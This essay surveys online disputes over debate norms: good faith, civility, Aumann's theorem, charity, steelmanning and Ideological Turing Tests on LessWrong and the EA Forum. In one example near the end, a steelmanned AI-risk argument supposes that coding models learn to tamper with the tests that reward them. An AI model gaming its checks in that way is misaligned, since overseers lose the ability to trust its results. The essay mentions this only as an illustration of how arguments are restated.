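Sabien's talk of "cooperation" and "defection" comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Davis thinks this is the wrong model for an argument. If your flatmate stops washing the dishes, you might stop too, because you do the chore for a shared benefit. But if Mara starts reasoning badly, Tom gains nothing by doing the same, and he can get things right without her help.

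gjm replied that this overlooks Davis's own assumption that people debate to win esteem. Suppose two people disagree about a hard question in theoretical physics, in front of an audience that knows less than they do. Each can cooperate, by doing the calculation carefully and reporting the result even if it is unwelcome, or defect, by making a vague argument designed to persuade.

| | The other calculates | The other persuades |
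|---|---|---|
| **You calculate** | You check each other's work and probably agree on the answer | You do a lot of work and may learn something, but the audience believes the other person |
| **You persuade** | The audience believes you | Nobody learns anything and opinions stay where they were |

gjm was not sure that this is strictly a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a person who calculates alone may still be better off than if both had merely persuaded. It is close enough to answer Davis's claim that people have no reason to argue worse than they can. But it doesn't do much for civility. Someone can present the vague argument with perfect courtesy, and someone else can do the calculation and be scornful about it. The audience makes cheating pay, because it can't tell a sound calculation from a confident bluff. Davis's preferred remedy is to build a culture in which people gain status by teaching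 others something true. He is pessimistic about getting them to care less about status.

He also worried that people would count finding an error in someone's calculation as "defection" because it feels adversarial. When opponents tell him to try harder to think of reasons they might be right, he becomes less inclined to believe them, because he suspects they would give him an argument if they had one. This inference is risky, because someone who has already explained a good argument twice to a person who misread it might make the same complaint.

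Other commenters said they couldn't do what Davis recommends. One found it harder to judge counterarguments honestly, or to come up with good ones, when the other person seemed uncooperative. This commenter asked for a collaborative norm partly to let others know that it would make the commenter easier to convince. The commenter who had criticised the market comparison thought that rules for people who never react to provocation would suit "a website called Never Wrong", and that a forum should be designed for people who reason fairly well but retaliate when they feel attacked.

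Davis agreed that insults and fighting can get in the way of argument. On LessWrong, however, he worried more about a group congratulating itself on its collaborative truth-seeking while shutting out new arguments because the people making them are not "charitable" enough. Both can happen, and which does more damage is partly an empirical question. Psychologists have tested how hostile comments affect readers.

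### "This is insane"

The quarrel between Davis and Sabien is a small test of the idea that manners don't matter. Before Sabien published his list, a draft went live by accident for about ten minutes, and Davis responded with a comment that began "This is insane." Sabien said Davis had ignored a request to read the full explanations before objecting to the summary. Davis said he had read them and they did not answer his objection.

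The argument grew worse over an imaginary exchange in Davis's post. One person asks whether the other is treating them as a cooperative partner. The other says no, the first person's arguments are bad, and they want to explain why in public, partly to raise their own status at the first person's expense. Davis considered this reply rude but in good faith, because the speaker is open about the motive. He supposed that Sabien would count it as a failure of "collaborative truth-seeking". Sabien answered that the reply broke none of his guidelines and that Davis was attacking a strawman. Davis then asked how it didn't break the guideline about behaving as if the other person is aiming at the truth. He had received no answer by the time he published another post defending himself.

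In that post he argued that critics can respond only to what an author has published. Authors can say on their own authority that a critic has misunderstood them. But an accusation of strawmanning implies that the critic is at fault, so he thinks the accuser should show which passage the critic distorted. He also named two experienced users who had read the guideline much as he had. A commenter replied that even a true accusation can be hard to prove, particularly if the accuser is reacting to a pattern built up over years.

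Davis has the better argument here. Sabien later admitted that he had worded the guideline poorly, so critics are hardly to blame for misreading it. But the episode also counts against ignoring manners, because "This is insane" gained Davis nothing and gave both men something else to argue about. Davis later wished he had used a nicer tone. He wrote that in his own culture the phrase would have been the least interesting part of the comment, and that he still didn't know Sabien's answer to his point about ideal reasoners.

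### Whether goodwill follows from the laws of reasoning

In *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”* (February 2023), Davis responds to Bensinger's list by asking readers to imagine guidelines for "physicist motors", as if physicists had their own kind of motor. Jet engines and electric motors both obey the laws of physics, but engineers build them differently. Similarly, any discussion that makes progress follows the laws of probability, but very different styles might work. Davis thinks a list of "basics" should contain the principles that explain why advice is good, such as how evidence works, rather than the advice itself.

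He finds it easy to say what would go wrong without most of Bensinger's elements. If people can win arguments by methods that work equally well for true and false claims, the group will often believe false ones. But he sees no such explanation for Goodwill, which prefers rewards to punishments, because he doesn't see why a group that punishes bad reasoning unusually harshly should reach less accurate conclusions. He accepts that goodwill may be necessary in many kinds of discussion, just as kicking is necessary in many martial arts but not in boxing. But he thinks that rewarding people for changing their minds can do harm. He tends to agree too readily in person with people he likes and then drift back to his old view, and praise would encourage the habit.

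Davis gives formal debate, including its courtroom version, as an example of a rougher method that works. People who have reached a conclusion tend to look for more arguments in its favour. In a debate, one side looks for arguments for a claim and the other for arguments against it, so a listener hears arguments that either side alone would have missed. Davis admits that the method has serious faults, since debaters rarely change their minds and a defence lawyer who finds evidence that would help the prosecution has no incentive to share it. Even so, he fears that friendly discussion could be worse, because people trying to be collaborative may let errors pass that an appointed opponent would have attacked.

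A commenter on the same post objected that all motors turn energy into motion, but plenty of discussion does not lead people towards the truth, so "rationalist discourse" could describe a real subset of discussion. The commenter was also less impressed than Davis by the record of trials and school debates. A later reviewer saw nothing odd about a book on motors for physicists, since it would differ from one for hobbyist boat builders, but thought the criticism of Goodwill was good.

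Sabien's worry about first drafts suggests an answer to Davis's question, since people who expect attacks have little reason to correct themselves. But that is a claim about human behaviour, not a law of probability, and whether it is true could depend on the group. A forum could reasonably put Goodwill on its list, but the moderators would need evidence about their own users to defend it.

Davis also thinks that Bensinger's advice to role-play being on the other person's side in an argument conflicts with the element against deception. Many communities would call it concern trolling, or pretending to share a group's aims in order to undermine them. This seems too harsh, because Bensinger openly recommended the practice as a way to conduct an argument, and a barrister who calls an opponent "my learned friend" deceives nobody about which side they are on.

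### What Aumann's theorem shows

Much of Davis's case relies on a result that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976, usually summarized as the claim that two people cannot agree to disagree. Aumann considered two people who reason perfectly by the rules of probability and start from a common prior, meaning that they would give the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. He also assumed that their current opinions are common knowledge, so each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. He proved that their opinions must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and never share it.

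A card game shows how opinions stated without reasons can carry enough information to produce agreement. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks Mara and Tom how likely it is to be the 1 or the 4. Mara learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Tom learns only whether it is the 4. Both know what kind of hint the other gets.

Suppose the card is the 1. Mara knows it is low, so she says 1/2. Tom knows only that it isn't the 4, so he says 1/3. Mara can infer from Tom's answer that the card isn't the 4, but she already knew that, so she repeats 1/2. If the card had been high, she would have worked out that it was the 3 and said 0. Tom therefore infers that the card is low and changes his answer to 1/2. They now agree, although neither has revealed their hint.

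The common prior is essential. Suppose Mara believes that the dealer favours the 1, making it three times as likely as any other card, while Tom believes that all four are equally likely. Each knows what the other assumes and sees no reason to adopt it. Mara's hint now leads her to 3/4. Tom still works out that the card is low and moves to 1/2. They continue to disagree, although both are honest and neither has made an arithmetic error.

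Davis relies especially on a related result. Once Mara has taken Tom's opinion fully into account, Tom shouldn't be able to predict whether she will consider the AI companies more or less reckless than he does. But real disagreements are predictable, and anyone who has watched these two argue can predict that Mara will still consider the companies more reckless. In *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World*, Davis concludes that in a typical lasting disagreement, at least one person is behaving as if they had some goal other than the truth.

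The theorem does not get him that far. It shows that if two people go on disagreeing, at least one of its conditions has failed, but not which one. They may have different priors. Commenters on Davis's post added several other possibilities:

- One person may wrongly suspect the other of lying, in which case two honest people can fail to converge.
- The theorem describes where ideal reasoners end up, and getting there may take far more calculation than any human could manage.
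- Either person may never have thought of the hypothesis that the other finds most convincing.
- They may disagree about what counts as evidence in the first place.

Davis's inference is reasonable when two people keep disagreeing about something like the date of a concert. It is much weaker for Mara and Tom, who have few precedents for judging how dangerous a new AI model is and could easily start from different priors.

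### Hidden motives and the meaning of "bad faith"

Davis's *Assume Bad Faith* (August 2023) defines bad faith as having real reasons that differ from one's apparent ones. A soldier in uniform who shoots at you is acting in good faith, since he is doing what he appears to be there to do, but a soldier who waves a white flag first is not. Davis thinks that hidden motives are everywhere, even in people who believe they have none ("There's always an angle"). He therefore sees little sense in treating bad faith as a rare offence and refusing to talk to anyone guilty of it, and finds it more useful to ask what a person's angle is.

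He counts unconscious bias as well as lying. If someone tells you that a green apple is red, you end up with the same false belief whether they lied or were wearing rose-coloured glasses. If you only want to know the colour, the main difference is that a liar will resist correction for longer.

Davis describes two ways to argue with people whose motives you can't trust. The first is to stick to the argument and treat motives as off-topic. He thinks this has most of the benefits of presuming good faith, without anyone having to believe that the other person is honest. The second, which he calls "full-contact psychoanalysis", allows both sides to question each other's motives as well as their arguments.

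He illustrates the second approach with an invented dispute between a factory owner who wants to expand onto neighbouring wetlands and a local environmental group that wants to stop the expansion. The regulator can block it to protect birds, but not to protect wetlands. The factory emits a gas called Examplene, so the group presents research showing that Examplene makes birds sad, and the owner presents newer research showing that it makes them happy. The two sides have disguised a conflict over land as a disagreement about birds, and neither really cares about the gas. Whoever wins, the public may end up with false beliefs about Examplene. If somebody could point out what each side wants, the two sides could bargain over the land without arguing about Examplene.

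Davis admits that this is hard to do well. He advises most people to stick to the argument and bring up motives only as a last resort, when the other person is stonewalling. Even then, he thinks an accusation of "bad faith" is too vague to answer. If Mara suspects Tom, she should say something like "I think you can't admit that your team is powerless, because you would have to consider resigning." Tom can then concede the point or give another reason for his view.

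One reviewer thought these strategies were reasonable but incomplete. In the reviewer's view, the advice to assume good faith exists to prevent the kind of spiral Sabien warned about. People can escape such a spiral without believing anything false if they remember that they may have misread the other person. Davis's advice to keep quiet about motives doesn't stop anyone from privately misjudging those motives.

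Another critic complained that Davis says other people misuse the term, then judges their advice to "assume good faith" as if they shared his definition. A writer on the EA Forum argued in more detail that bad faith requires *intentional* misrepresentation. The examples Davis borrows from Wikipedia all describe deliberate acts, such as an attorney prosecuting a case she knows to be false. People also still call a mistake a good-faith one after learning that it came from bias. In a pay negotiation, both sides openly seek the best deal they can get, so good faith can't mean a disinterested search for truth. It limits the methods they may use to pursue their own interests.

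The EA Forum writer seems to be right about ordinary usage, and the definition of bad faith affects the larger dispute. If bad faith includes unconscious bias, nearly everyone sometimes argues in bad faith. If it means deliberate deception, evidence that people have many hidden motives does little to show how common it is. Sabien could be right that misunderstandings far outnumber deliberate deceptions, and Davis could also be right that few people argue without a hidden motive.

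### Politeness as concealment

*Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue* (Davis, 2023) makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. Davis writes that politeness largely consists of hiding information that somebody would rather not reveal, which is why people distinguish an honest opinion from "just being polite". Someone who cares above all about accuracy will therefore sometimes be tactless. Davis grants that this may be a poor way to live an ordinary life.

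Davis's first example is a scene from the film *The Invention of Lying*, set in a world where people say whatever is on their minds. A woman on a date takes a call from her mother and says, in front of the man, that he is not very attractive and doesn't earn much. Davis asks why the man should mind, since she thought so anyway and an ideal decision-maker is never worse off for having more information.

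His second example comes from the physicist Richard Feynman's recollections of the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos. Niels Bohr, by then one of the most famous physicists alive, asked to see the young Feynman before meeting the senior staff. Feynman told him that his first idea wouldn't work and that the second was a little better but had a "damn fool idea in it", and they argued for about two hours. Bohr's son later explained that Feynman was the only one who wasn't afraid of Bohr and that the others said yes to everything.

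This is good evidence that deference can do harm, but Bohr needed someone who would tell him an idea was bad, and a polite but fearless physicist might have been just as useful as one who said "damn fool". The story does support a more limited worry, that civility rules may lead people to treat plain disagreement with a respected figure as rude.

A reviewer pointed out that humans shouldn't necessarily drop their manners just because an ideal reasoner would have none. An ideal reasoner wouldn't need to stop and think either, but a human who wants to reason better should probably do so more. Davis himself had made much the same point in his post on betting, arguing that people can't become ideal reasoners by copying how ideal reasoners behave.

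Other replies denied that tactlessness brings more honesty. *Lack of Social Grace Is a Lack of Skill* (2025), another LessWrong post, gives the example of asking someone "why do you care about something boring like horses?" The question was a mistake and produced no extra information. Under Davis's post on social grace, one commenter thought that LessWrong users were the last people who needed encouragement to be less gracious, and claimed to be blunt and honest while still making people feel listened to. Another pointed out that bluntness can help the speaker by provoking responses but make the listener reason worse, because irritated people resist whatever the irritating person believes.

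### Jade, Ruby and the colour swatches

In his 2026 reply to Sabien, Davis argues that cooperation itself can lead people to wrong answers. He imagines Jade, who sees 20% of non-green things as green, and Ruby, who sees 20% of non-red things as red. They quarrel over a series of grey objects, because Jade thinks 20% are green and none are red, while Ruby thinks 20% are red and none are green. A mediator urges them to trust each other more. Jade insists only when Ruby denies that something is green, and Ruby insists only when Jade denies that something is red. If each tries to see things the other's way, they will be happier, but they will wrongly agree that 20% of the objects are green and 20% are red.

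To get the right answer, Jade has to refuse to see red where there is none and insist on comparing the object with standard colour swatches. Davis thinks people can also trade beliefs in ordinary arguments. When someone says "you have a point about X, but I was right about Y", they may have weighed the evidence, or they may have given up X in exchange for Y without noticing. He recognises that Sabien does not want people to trade beliefs, but he thinks they naturally will if they treat disagreements like conflicts between friends.

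One commenter answered that honest reporting is already a form of cooperation, since people in a real contest would hide what they knew. Another thought that Davis's broad definition of dishonesty misses an important difference. When a computer analysis shows that the objects are grey, Ruby might say "oh, my bad", or might instead change the subject or fly into a rage. Davis's definition covers both cases, but Jade has good reason to treat them differently.

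Refusing to give way would also not be enough if some of the objects really were green. Ruby would see a fifth of those as red and sincerely reject Jade's correct reports. To settle such cases, they would need to agree to use the swatches and accept the result. Sabien asks for something similar when he tells people to name a fair test of their suspicions. Jade and Ruby could do all of this without being polite, as long as neither became too angry to look at the swatches.

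## The case for accurate understanding over charity and steelmanning

Sabien's advice to presume good faith and Davis's advice to stick to the argument don't much help people who have misunderstood the argument. Several prominent writers on the two forums, including Yudkowsky, Bensinger and GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, think that charity and steelmanning, the usual safeguards against misunderstanding, often cause it. In their view, people should try to find out what an opponent really believes, and treat this as separate from being kind or looking for better arguments.

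### Where the ideas came from

The "principle of charity" began as a technical idea in the philosophy of language. Neil Wilson named it in 1959 as a rule for working out whom a speaker means by a name. The rule is to choose the person who makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. Suppose Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and married Boadicea, a British queen who lived a century later. Under Wilson's rule, Charles means Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

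W. V. Quine applied the idea to translation in *Word and Object* (1960). If your translation has a speaker saying something absurd, the translation is probably wrong. In the 1970s Donald Davidson argued that interpreters have to start by assuming that people are right about most things, because you can't tell what people's words mean without some idea of what they believe, and vice versa. Davidson imagined a companion who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl". The two kinds of boat differ in where the rear mast stands. If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, they probably use the word "yawl" differently from you.

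These philosophers used charity to find out what someone means, not to be kind or to repair bad arguments. Popular definitions now ask for more. The Wikipedia definition, quoted in the LessWrong post *Authors Have a Responsibility to Communicate Clearly*, calls for the most rational reading of a statement and, for an argument, the "best, strongest possible interpretation". The Ethics Centre's *Ethics Explainer* advises people to understand a view in its strongest form before rejecting it. That is close to steelmanning, though some writers still separate charity and steelmanning. For example, *"Steelmanning" and Interpretive Charity*, on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, describes them as two different good habits.

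The idea of steelmanning appeared on the forums before the word did. In 2008 Steven Kaas, who wrote the blog Black Belt Bayesian, advised people who want to produce truth to fix their opponents' arguments for them. To win, he wrote, you must fight not only the creature you meet but "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse". The earliest use of the word identified in Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) is in an essay on statistics by Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford.

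The economist Bryan Caplan (2011), on the blog Econlib, proposed the Ideological Turing Test to check a claim by the economist Paul Krugman that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. The computer scientist Alan Turing had suggested testing whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation, and Caplan wanted to test whether he could pass for a liberal. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

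He considered the ability to pass the test "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He also thought that a position is less likely to be true if people who can explain it correctly still reject it. One of his readers pointed out that people with minority views learn the majority's views by living among them, so a libertarian at a liberal university might pass without being especially open-minded.

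### Steelmanning as a source of misunderstanding

In the 2016 essay *Against Steelmanning*, the blogger Ozy Brennan warns that people judge the strength of an argument by their own assumptions. In Brennan's example, a liberal who tries to improve a Marxist's argument will probably remove whatever sounds wrong to a liberal, which may be what makes the argument Marxist.

*ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (Bensinger, 2022) collects several later statements of this kind. In a comment on Brennan's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the Ideological Turing Test is the right tool for communication. He thought steelmanning was useful mainly to people who have met an idea only in a garbled form. For example, someone who knows quantum mechanics only from the New Age author Deepak Chopra would be wise to imagine what a competent physicist might say before rejecting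 it. But someone who does this to the person they are talking to is treating that person as if they garble ideas the way Chopra does.

Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions. Tom could offer Mara a steelman to show his own assumptions, by telling her which similar claim he would find plausible. Or he could tell her that he rejects her reason for a claim but accepts the claim on other grounds, and ask whether that is enough to move on. If she said no, he would have to accept that, because the rest of her case might depend on her original reason.

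Karnofsky wrote in 2017 that he tries to avoid strawmanning, steelmanning and nitpicking, and that he tries to respond to the premises behind people's most important decisions. He found steelmanned versions of his own arguments unsatisfying because they "rarely resemble my actual views". In a private Facebook thread that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that an attempted steelman is usually weaker than the original argument. He also thought it was false to pretend that someone has a good argument when they don't.

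Yudkowsky repeated the objection in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said he didn't believe in steelmanning and wanted people to describe his position as he would describe it. When Fridman replied that steelmanning means the most charitable interpretation, Yudkowsky said he didn't want people to interpret him charitably either. But he added that if one reading of his words sounds stupid and another fits the rest of what he has said, listeners should choose the second. If they choose a reading only because it sounds a little less crazy, and can't see why he would believe it, they have probably misunderstood him. This is quite close to the philosophers' original principle, because Yudkowsky wants listeners to use everything they know about him to work out what he means, without trying to improve it.

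Yudkowsky and Karnofsky write from long experience of having strangers restate their views, and Yudkowsky's views in particular rely on premises that many people find odd. But they aren't impartial judges of whether a steelman is better than the original, since few authors would agree that a stranger had improved their argument.

### Bensinger's objection to "charity"

Bensinger objects to charity more strongly than to steelmanning, because at least a person who claims to be steelmanning has announced a change to the argument. What someone believes is a question of fact. He thinks charity tempts people to treat it as a game in which they must award each player a fair number of points. He would replace the single word with several norms:

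- Keep discussions civil.
- Watch for your own tendency to strawman people.
- Try to pass their Ideological Turing Test, which for Bensinger means describing the substance of their views and not imitating their jargon.
- Use steelmen to help you think of new ideas.

He also wants people to look for cruxes, the points on which somebody would change their mind. These norms are compatible but can conflict in practice. Tom could tell Mara, "You mean that safety teams can't block a release, and that's rubbish", which would be accurate but rude. Or he could try so hard to spare her feelings that he describes her opinion as milder than it is. If they both call the norm "charity", Tom may not notice that his kindness has made him inaccurate.

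Bensinger thinks people also exploit the ambiguity. Intellectuals tend to resist complaints about tone, so someone who wants to call a critic a jerk can say "you're being uncharitable" and get less pushback. People can also use the phrase to dismiss an accurate summary that happens to make a conclusion sound absurd. He once suspected that the vagueness was somewhat useful, because it lets people abandon a bad claim with little embarrassment by saying they had meant the better one all along. He later decided this wasn't a good enough reason to keep the word.

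One reader asked for examples, because in their experience people use "charity" only as a reminder not to be unfair. Another had heard of a debating website whose moderators took the principle to mean that people are basically good, and so banned cynical arguments, which ruled out some questions about corruption. The example is second-hand, but it shows how a rule about interpretation can turn into a rule about what people may conclude.

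The best defence of deliberately leaning towards generosity is that one of the two possible mistakes does more harm than the other. A philosopher writing for USC Dornsife, part of the University of Southern California, notes that we can miss the merit in someone's view or see merit that isn't there. In the philosopher's account, charity treats the first mistake as worse because it stops people learning from each other and getting along. Bensinger accepts part of this, since he wants people to correct for a bias against their political enemies. An older LessWrong comment, *Principle of charity trades off epistemic rationality*, grants that charity can help as a correction but recommends searching harder for reasonable interpretations.

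A longer search seems the better remedy because it helps whichever way a reader is biased, whereas nobody knows how much extra generosity would be right. The harm each mistake would do still matters for how to reply. Under Sabien's distinction between bets and beliefs, Tom can respond to the more generous reading because a mistake in that direction does less harm, without becoming any surer that it is what Mara meant.

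### Replies in defence of steelmanning

JP Addison (2023) answered these critics in the EA Forum post *In favor of steelmanning*. Addison argued that the person doing the steelmanning decides which version of an argument is strongest, since the purpose is to improve that person's own understanding.

Suppose a friend sees that you are sad and says you should get a dog, but you don't much like dogs. If you try to pass your friend's Ideological Turing Test, you will focus on how joyful dogs are and remain unconvinced. If you instead focus on the part that appeals to you, that the dog lies beside your friend and makes the house feel less empty, you may realise you should get a cat. Your friend never argued for a cat and would be right to object if you attributed the idea to them, but you have learned something that an accurate summary of their view might have missed.

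Addison compares the result of steelmanning to fan fiction and advises people to say when they are writing it. In a comment, Chana Messinger liked the comparison because it removes the suggestion that the steelmanner can state your views better than you can. Addison would try to understand people while talking to them and play with their ideas afterwards, in private. One reader asked why anyone would then invent a stronger argument when they could look one up. Looking one up works well for well-studied subjects but doesn't help much when an argument is new.

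Another commenter on Addison's post, Brendan Mooney, who teaches undergraduates to be charitable, doubted that anyone chooses between the two techniques in the middle of a conversation. He suggested that steelmanning and passing an ITT are acts, like telling the truth, while charity is a virtue, like honesty. A charitable person takes unwelcome ideas seriously, sometimes by attending to the speaker's exact thoughts and sometimes by following a better thought nearby. Mooney compared this to riding a skateboard, where you develop a sense of balance instead of stopping to ask which way to lean. This is a believable description of a skilled debater, but it gives a beginner little guidance, and it keeps the word "charity", which Bensinger considers too vague to be useful.

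Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, argues that Bensinger has it backwards. Davis usually wants to understand the world, whereas the Ideological Turing Test measures how well you understand someone's picture of it. He couldn't pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think learning to do so would be worth the time. He also doesn't expect critics to pass the test for his own views before they criticise him, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. This seems right, and it is a strong reason not to require people to pass the test before joining a debate, since someone may spot a false premise in an argument without being able to reproduce the rest of it.

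Davis thinks steelmanning comes naturally to anyone who wants to learn. If a critic's objection is flawed but could be repaired, Davis would rather repair it and find out whether it exposes a weakness in his own ideas. He compares this to programming, where he often accepts a colleague's suggested change to his code with some alterations. He says this is so ordinary among programmers that they have no name for it.

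The analogy is limited because programmers can usually run the altered code to see whether it works, whereas the two sides of an argument about AI risk may disagree about which version is better. Also, nobody mistakes altered code for a report of what the colleague believes. Davis accepts that some people who believe they are steelmanning make arguments worse, and that asking them to restate the original is then a "crucial remedy". He would ask the same of someone who keeps strawmanning him, but he thinks needing to ask is a sign that something has gone wrong.

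In a later review of his own post, Davis complained that the community had completely reversed Kaas's advice in less than a decade, and that the only stated reason was the authority of "Eliezer and Holden". The complaint is partly fair, because Kaas told people to fix opponents' arguments *for them*, while Yudkowsky told people who wanted to think up better arguments not to involve the other person. But Yudkowsky did give reasons, and he did not object to people looking for better arguments on their own.

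One of two LessWrong staff members whom Davis asked for their views said that both practices are good for different things and that people should remember each of them from time to time. An ITT helps you have a conversation that changes minds, while a steelman helps you explore the possible arguments, though you may spend the time on one that nobody believes. Trying to settle which matters more felt to them like "some kind of culture war". Another commenter suggested that steelmanning is best for *positions* and the ITT for *people*. You need the best arguments on both sides, whoever thought of them, to judge whether a claim is true, but you need to know what someone thinks to persuade or negotiate with them.

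This distinction removes much of the disagreement, but people in a real argument often have both aims. Critics of the AI safety movement, for example, want to refute a position that thousands of people hold for different reasons. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the movement has "no standard argument to respond to". They therefore focus on its central figure, Yudkowsky, and his recent book with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A critic who does this can be fair to both authors without answering other people's reasons for worrying about AI.

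A steelman can also help two people discover that they already agree. One of Bensinger's readers described arguing for more than an hour with a religious person about whether free will is compatible with a predictable world. The other person had believed the two were compatible all along, because God knows the future and people are still free, and had objected only to the reader's misleading wording. If either had offered the other's view in their own terms, they might have found this out in minutes. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) quotes a rule for criticism from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that covers such cases: you should restate a position so well that your target wishes they had thought of putting it that way. Such a restatement improves on the original, and the person who holds the view still gets to approve it.

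### When a stronger version misleads

The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey (2016) argue in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* that people can wrongly construct versions of an argument that are too strong, which they call "iron man" fallacies. They also distinguish three ways of making an opponent look weak: distorting their argument, picking out the weakest argument on their side, or inventing one that nobody made. Skeptic Ink draws a parallel with steelmanners, who may amend an argument, deliberately shift attention to a better part of it, or make up a strong one.

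Strengthening an argument can be wrong when the audience needs to know how good the original was. If a politician makes a muddled remark about tariffs and a friendly commentator turns it into a sensible policy, voters will think the politician had a plan. In Noahpinion's *Against steelmanning*, the economics writer Noah Smith describes turning down an editor at *The Washington Post* who wanted a series making the strongest possible case for Donald Trump's economic proposals. The editor thought readers would trust criticism more if it followed a fair hearing, but Smith thought it was usually a bad idea to make arguments look stronger than they are.

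Answering the weak version of an argument can be fair. Econlib's *Strawmen, Steelmen, and Bad Faith* agrees with Caplan that you are not attacking a straw man if your opponent really makes that argument. If Mara says the minimum wage has no costs, Tom can point one out, even though economists have more careful arguments for the minimum wage. He would be strawmanning only if he then claimed to have refuted the economists.

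Readers who defer easily face a further risk. The EA Forum post *Strawmen, steelmen, and mithrilmen* (mithril is a super-strong metal in Tolkien's novels) describes people who treat an argument as much stronger than it is and accept it without understanding the reasons. Habitually assuming that a respected author must have a point can therefore protect a bad argument from criticism. Passing an Ideological Turing Test guards against this somewhat, because you can't explain reasons you have only taken on trust.

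### How well people understand their opponents

If most people could already describe their opponents' views accurately, a norm of passing ITTs would be easy to follow but might add little. Econlib describes a 1972 study that ran something like Caplan's test long before he named it. Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked student "hawks" and "doves" on the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. Other hawks rejected more of the hawk statements written by doves than of those written by fellow hawks, and doves likewise rejected more of the dove statements written by hawks. Students on each side apparently had a somewhat distorted picture of the other.

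Two newer studies are more encouraging. *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* randomly assigned American partisans to write 100 words beginning either "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". Both sides imitated the other convincingly. Brand and colleagues recruited 1,200 people in Britain who disagreed about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit. Half wrote three reasons for their own side and three that an opponent might give. A writer passed if opponents agreed with the imitation reasons at least as much as with reasons from people who held the view. The researchers found high mutual understanding on all three topics. Those who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational, though it's unclear whether understanding reduces contempt or contempt prevents understanding.

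*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites work by Yeomans (2022) in which people often failed to describe the other side fairly, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. They also had trouble recognising a straw man.

These tests measure different things, so the results needn't conflict. Writing "I'm a vegan because I don't want animals to suffer" is fairly easy. Bensinger wants people to describe how someone's beliefs fit together, which is much harder when the argument has several unfamiliar steps, as arguments about AI often do. Someone could list three believable reasons for worrying about AI and have no idea why Yudkowsky rejects a particular safety plan.

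### One argument in three versions

An argument about AI training shows what people gain and lose by each approach. Nate Soares told Spencer Greenberg, the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, "You don't get what you train for." Suppose that Tom wants to respond. He could answer any of three versions:

- **As stated:** You don't get what you train for.
- **As an ITT restatement:** Training selects for good results during training, but it doesn't let you choose the desires that produce them. Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction and gave them a liking for tasty food, which worked well while food was scarce. Their descendants invented junk food and made themselves ill. A powerful AI could likewise behave well in training and turn out to want something else once it has new options.
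- **As a steelman:** Developers can reward only what they can measure. A coding model that earns a reward whenever its program passes some tests may learn to tamper with the tests. More capable models will find more tricks of this kind, and people will find them harder to detect.

If Tom answers the sentence as stated, he won't risk adding anything of his own. But he may waste time pointing out that developers who train a model to translate French usually get a model that translates French, which Soares presumably knows.

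The restatement gives Tom a version of the argument that Soares would recognise. Greenberg offered a similar one on the podcast, using evolution and food, and Soares answered "That's right". Soares added that anyone who looked at early humans might have thought everything was going well. Tom's version needs this point too, since without it he might reply that developers would notice the problem in testing. This approach takes effort, and Tom may end up understanding exactly an argument he considers hopeless. He might think that evolution is a poor guide to machine learning, because engineers can examine a model and retrain it.

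Tom would learn more from the steelman in that case. It doesn't mention evolution, and he could check it by watching what models do. But it is a different argument. Tom could answer it by proposing tests that a model can't alter, but that wouldn't answer Soares's argument. Our ancestors couldn't cheat evolution's measure, since animals either leave descendants or they don't, yet people still came to want things other than descendants. The steelman is also easier to defend, partly because it claims less. Models that cheat on tests would be a serious nuisance, but showing that they would cause a catastrophe takes further argument. So if Tom refuted the steelman and announced that he had answered the strongest version of Soares's argument, he would mislead his readers, even if he meant to be generous.

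The LessWrong post *Doing principle-of-charity better* (2025) recommends never applying charity silently. It suggests that people who find a remark absurd say so, ask whether the speaker meant something else, and then respond to that. This is especially useful when a remark has one reading that is true but trivial and another that is interesting but probably false. For example, Soares's claim that "you don't get what you train for" could mean only that training is imperfect, or that powerful AI systems will end up with desires nobody chose. It isn't obvious which reading is more charitable, because the second is more interesting but may be wrong. The post recommends asking which was meant, or answering both.

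The post's advice on suspected bad faith is much like Sabien's. The post also advises against writing "disingenuous" to mean "misleading", because "disingenuous" is an accusation of deceit and many people who use it may not realise that.

This takes more work than choosing one interpretation and attacking it, a drawback acknowledged in the post. But Tom could do most of it in three sentences. He could say that he takes Soares to mean that training can't determine an AI's desires, and explain why he disagrees. He could add that they agree if Soares means only that training is imperfect. And he could say that he finds the argument about tampering with tests more worrying, and make clear that this argument is his own, not Soares's.

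## The case for enforcing civility

Users are free to ignore the advice of Sabien, Davis and Bensinger, and moderators have to decide how to respond when they do. Moderators on both forums argue that some norms need penalties, because a few users can make a site so unpleasant that others stop writing for it.

### The well-kept garden

Habryka has defended his moderation partly by appealing to *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, an essay Yudkowsky wrote in LessWrong's first year. Yudkowsky argued that an online community has to stay fun to survive, because anyone can join or leave. He thought that moderators who wait for an undeniable offence will act far too late, and wrote that he had seen rationalist communities die "because they trusted their moderators too little".

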